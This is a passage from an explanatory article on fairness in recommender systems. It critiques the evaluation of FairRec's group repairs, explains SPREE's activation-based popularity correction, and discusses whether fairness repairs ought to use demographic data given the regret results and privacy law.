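| FGCNN | 0.1773 | 0.3413 | +92% | 0.5523 | 0.3954 | −28% |

The paper's text reports an 87.72% increase for Wide&Deep, but the increase calculated from the published scores is 79.6%. The higher figure is close to the average over all four models.

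All 32 gaps that Guo and colleagues report shrank, by 6% to 39%. The gaps in popularity alignment shrank least. For DeepFM on Amazon, where the groups are not demographic, the mismatch in the worst groups fell by 29.79%, from 0.0245 to 0.0172, but the largest gap between groups fell by only 10%.

The gaps in the table are also only the largest that FairRec's search found. For DeepFM, Guo and colleagues found a gap of 0.6226 when they tested every group, so the figure of 0.5772 for the gap before the repair is too low. The search may also have missed the largest gap that remained after the repair.

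The software may keep the sign of the popularity mismatch, as the printed formula does. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, the worst tenth of groups had an average mismatch of 0.0122, but the largest gap between two groups was 0.0592. If a mismatch can't be negative, at least one group must have averaged 0.0592 or more, about five times the average for the worst tenth. That is possible, but negative mismatches would explain the figures more easily. In that case, the trial helped groups whose lists were too popular and ignored groups whose lists were too obscure.

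### Would the improvement last?

Groups with extremely low scores tend to score higher on a second test, because bad luck contributed to their low scores. In the earlier calculation with 200 equally well-served groups of 25 users, the 20 groups with the lowest MRR would score about 0.12 below the true average by chance alone. With new test data, they would rise by about 0.12 even if their recommendations stayed the same. The worst groups in the Wide&Deep trial rose by 0.14.

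Guo and colleagues describe only one held-back item per user and no second split, so they apparently used the same test items to choose the groups and to measure the repair. If so, the change in the scores can't come from a new draw of test items, which would explain much of the improvement if they had used different items for each step. But many of the treated groups may have scored low by chance rather than because they were badly served, and the trial doesn't show that the repair would help them find the next item they want.

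How the re-ranker raised MRR so much also matters. Guo and colleagues call their method simple and cite *The Winner Takes it All* (Gomez, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which addresses a different problem, fairness to teachers of online courses. It regulates how many recommendations go to courses from each country and how high those courses rank. A related method by Gómez, Boratto and Salamó does the same for continents, with a negligible loss in effectiveness.

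Unlike either of these goals, raising MRR requires a re-ranker to identify the course a learner will choose next and move it up the list. If Guo and colleagues' re-ranker learned from the training data which courses the model ranks too low for a group, the gain could carry over to new choices. If it used the held-back courses themselves, the gain would be meaningless. The paper does not explain which information the re-ranker used.

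A better trial would keep selection and evaluation apart:

1. Choose the worst groups using one set of held-back items.
2. Randomly assign half of these groups to the repair and leave the other half as they are.
3. Measure both halves with a second set of items that neither the selection nor the re-ranker has used.

Extreme scores tend to move back toward the average. This would benefit both halves equally, so any further difference between them would come from the repair.

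### What the repair costs

The unfairness score can fall because the best-served groups get worse recommendations. Re-ranking only the lists of the worst-served groups avoids this, since changing one person's film list leaves everyone else's unchanged. But when items are scarce, changing some people's lists can still affect others. If a job site shows a vacancy to more people, each applicant has a smaller chance of getting it.

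The users whose recommendations are changed may themselves be worse off. In the thriller example, more variety reduced the expected number of clicks. Guo and colleagues improved one measure at a time and reported only that measure, so their results don't show whether users who got more varied lists also got less accurate ones. They conclude that the repair had "little negative impact" on performance but give no figures to support this.

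### Treating the next-worst groups

Improving recommendations for only the worst-served group often barely narrows the largest gap between groups. Suppose the best-served group has an MRR of 0.60 and the three worst-served have 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. If an engineer raises the lowest score to 0.30, the gap shrinks only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the second-worst group is now the worst. The engineer has to improve all three to narrow the gap noticeably.

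This is the practical case for FairAS, a tool by Wu and colleagues that also looks for groups just above the bottom. They report that treating these additional groups improved fairness by an average of 70.27% over FairRec. The size of the benefit depends on what the percentage refers to. FairRec's repair reduced DeepFM's MRR gap on MovieLens by 0.18. If FairAS made that reduction 70.27% larger, the remaining gap would be 0.27. If it instead made the gap left by FairRec 70.27% smaller, the remaining gap would be 0.12.

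Treating more groups also tends to help more people, whichever tool found the groups. To find out how much FairAS itself contributes, a tester could have the engineer re-rank lists for the same number of users with each tool, for example 500. The comparison could also include groups picked from a complete table of averages.

### Adjusting popularity for each user

SPREE, the method that Schirmer and colleagues developed to improve popularity alignment, works inside the model instead of on the finished list. As a transformer such as SASRec processes a user's history, it computes activations, rows of numbers that later determine the item scores. SPREE shifts these numbers to make the recommendations more or less popular. It doesn't retrain the recommender:

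1. The program creates artificial histories, some containing only popular items and others only unpopular ones.
2. It runs both kinds through the recommender and averages the activations for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from popular toward unpopular items.
3. It finds the place in the network where a simple classifier can best distinguish the two kinds of history. This is usually the last layer, at the most recent item.
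4. It trains a small linear model, f, to estimate each user's popularity mismatch from the activations x at that place.
5. When the recommender produces a list, the program replaces x with a shifted version:

x* = x + λ × f(x) × v

The number λ sets the overall strength of the correction. The mismatch estimated by f is the share of items in the user's history that are no more popular than the median recommended item, minus one half. If 70% of the films in someone's history meet that condition, the mismatch is +0.2 and SPREE moves the list toward less popular films. A share of 30% gives a mismatch of −0.2 and moves the list toward more popular films. At 50%, the mismatch is zero and SPREE makes no correction.

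Schirmer and colleagues compared SPREE with a version that pushes everyone toward less popular items by the same amount. For each version, they used the strongest setting that lowered NDCG by at most 10%. The table gives the popularity calibration error for lists of 100, where lower is better:

| Data | No correction | SPREE | Same push for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
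| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| RateBeer | 0.321 | 0.293 | worse than no correction |
| Foursquare | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.509 |

SPREE improved alignment on all four data sets, though only slightly on Foursquare, where SASRec's lists already matched users' histories well on average. Across the strengths tested, recommendation quality stayed about the same on Foursquare and the smaller MovieLens data set and rose slightly on RateBeer. The uniform push more than doubled the error on two data sets. It did slightly better than SPREE on the larger MovieLens data set, which is surprising because the lists there were already too obscure on average.

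Making every user's recommendations less popular by the same amount can increase the average mismatch with their histories. Suppose three users get lists that are one percentage point too obscure and a fourth gets a list that is three points too popular. The average size of the mismatch is 1.5 points. Lowering the popularity of every list by two points helps the fourth user but leaves the other three with lists that are three points too obscure, so the average rises to 2.5. Moving each list toward its user's history could remove the mismatch without changing the average popularity of the recommendations. SPREE's results fit this pattern, since the average log popularity changed by no more than 4%.

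Personalized Popularity, another method that Schirmer and colleagues tested, also improved alignment. It promotes items the user has chosen before, which works for restaurants and stations that people visit repeatedly. On the other three data sets, it steadily lowered recommendation quality because their users mostly want something new.

SPREE corrects only the middle of the popularity distribution, so it may not help someone who likes both obscure films and blockbusters but gets only moderately popular ones. The method also works only if the model has suitable items of the right popularity close to what it would otherwise recommend. An outside tester can't use it, because it requires access to the model's activations.

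Schirmer and colleagues did not report SPREE's results by demographic group. If older users' lists are much too popular and younger users' lists are about right, SPREE could narrow the gap without using age data. But f, the function that estimates the mismatch, is trained mostly on data from the majority, so it may be less accurate for a small group. An operator should therefore compare the groups again after applying SPREE.

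### Should the repair use demographic data?

A re-ranker that helps only women over 56 needs data on users' gender and age. The argument for using this data is that a recommender without it tends to favour majority tastes. Ling and Ziani (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and the platform recommends K items to each. Regret is the total value that users miss compared with the best possible lists for people with their characteristics.

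The proof has three steps:

1. A group-blind policy has no information about the user who is arriving, so on average it can't do better than the best single list for the whole population.
2. Suppose one group makes up a share α of the users and would gain an average of d from a different list. A platform that recognises the group could give its members that list and everyone else the population's list. The average value per user would rise by α × d.
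3. The group-blind policy therefore loses at least α × d per user on average. After T users, its regret is at least T × α × d.

A platform that ignores group membership will keep giving some users worse recommendations whenever at least one group would do better with a list other than the one that is best for the population as a whole. More data doesn't help, because a platform that has learned the population's average taste perfectly still can't tell users apart. In one of Ling and Ziani's examples, two thirds of the users want one item and the rest want another, so a platform that recommends the same single item to everyone will always fail at least a third of them.

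This argument for demographic data is weaker than it may seem, because "group-blind" in the proof means that the platform knows nothing about the current user, including their history. A film service that ignores gender but uses viewing history is not group-blind in this sense. The result applies most directly to new users, and a few questions about their taste might help them more than a question about their gender.

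Knowing the group doesn't generally stop regret from growing in proportion to time either, as Ling and Ziani acknowledge, because people within a group differ. Suppose half of the users are men and half are women, and everyone likes either film A or film B:

| | Like film A | Like film B | Satisfied if everyone gets A | Satisfied if men get A and women get B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
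| Women | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| All users | 60% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

Using gender narrows the gap from 40 to 20 percentage points, but 30% of the users still get the wrong film. The 40% of women who like film A are worse off, because the service now treats them as typical women. The service could use viewing histories to identify these women.

Small groups are hard to serve well even when the platform knows who belongs to them. Ling and Ziani show that for any learning method there are situations in which a group's regret is at least proportional to the square root of its number of visits. Dividing by the number of visits shows that, in this worst case, a group with a hundredth of the visits has a minimum loss per visit ten times as large. Intersectional groups are most at risk because they are often tiny.

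The platform can learn separately for each combination of groups or pool data from the larger groups a user belongs to. Ling and Ziani compared both approaches in simulations with 15 items. Their groups were members of eight Goodreads book clubs and fans of nine board-game themes, rather than demographic groups. For the book clubs, the best pooling method worked better than separate learning, but the researchers had set each user's taste to the average of their clubs' tastes. For board games, where people in several groups could have quite different tastes from each group as a whole, separate learning usually worked better. A repair for older women should therefore not assume that their tastes lie halfway between those of older people and women.

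Privacy and legal concerns weigh against these possible gains. A repair aimed at groups needs the attributes of everyone it is meant to help, whereas a fairness test can use a sample of volunteers. People who prefer not to state their age or religion would miss out unless the operator inferred what they chose to withhold. Combining attributes makes the data more revealing, since knowing that someone belongs to a group of seven people defined by gender, age and occupation nearly identifies them.

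The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data that reveal ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not special categories, but they are still personal data, so an operator needs a legal basis for using them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment agencies to classify people or refer them to jobs on the basis of sex, race or religion. A job site that counts as an employment agency would therefore take a serious legal risk if it re-ranked vacancies by users' gender, even to make its recommendations fairer.

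Some methods use demographic data during training but not afterwards. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* presents FairGENRec, which first trains with sensitive attributes and penalises any overlap between them and the vectors that represent a user's interests. A second stage replaces the sensitive attributes with other user features. The paper reports better accuracy and fairness on three data sets. This approach suits a recommender that relies on stereotypes, but it may do little for a group that gets poor recommendations because the model has too little data about its members.

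An operator can test whether a repair needs demographic data by comparing one that uses only users' histories, such as SPREE or improving recommendations for light users, with one that also uses group membership. It could measure how much each repair helps the worst-served groups in a sample of users who have agreed to share their attributes. If the history-only repair works about as well, there is little reason to collect everyone's demographic data.
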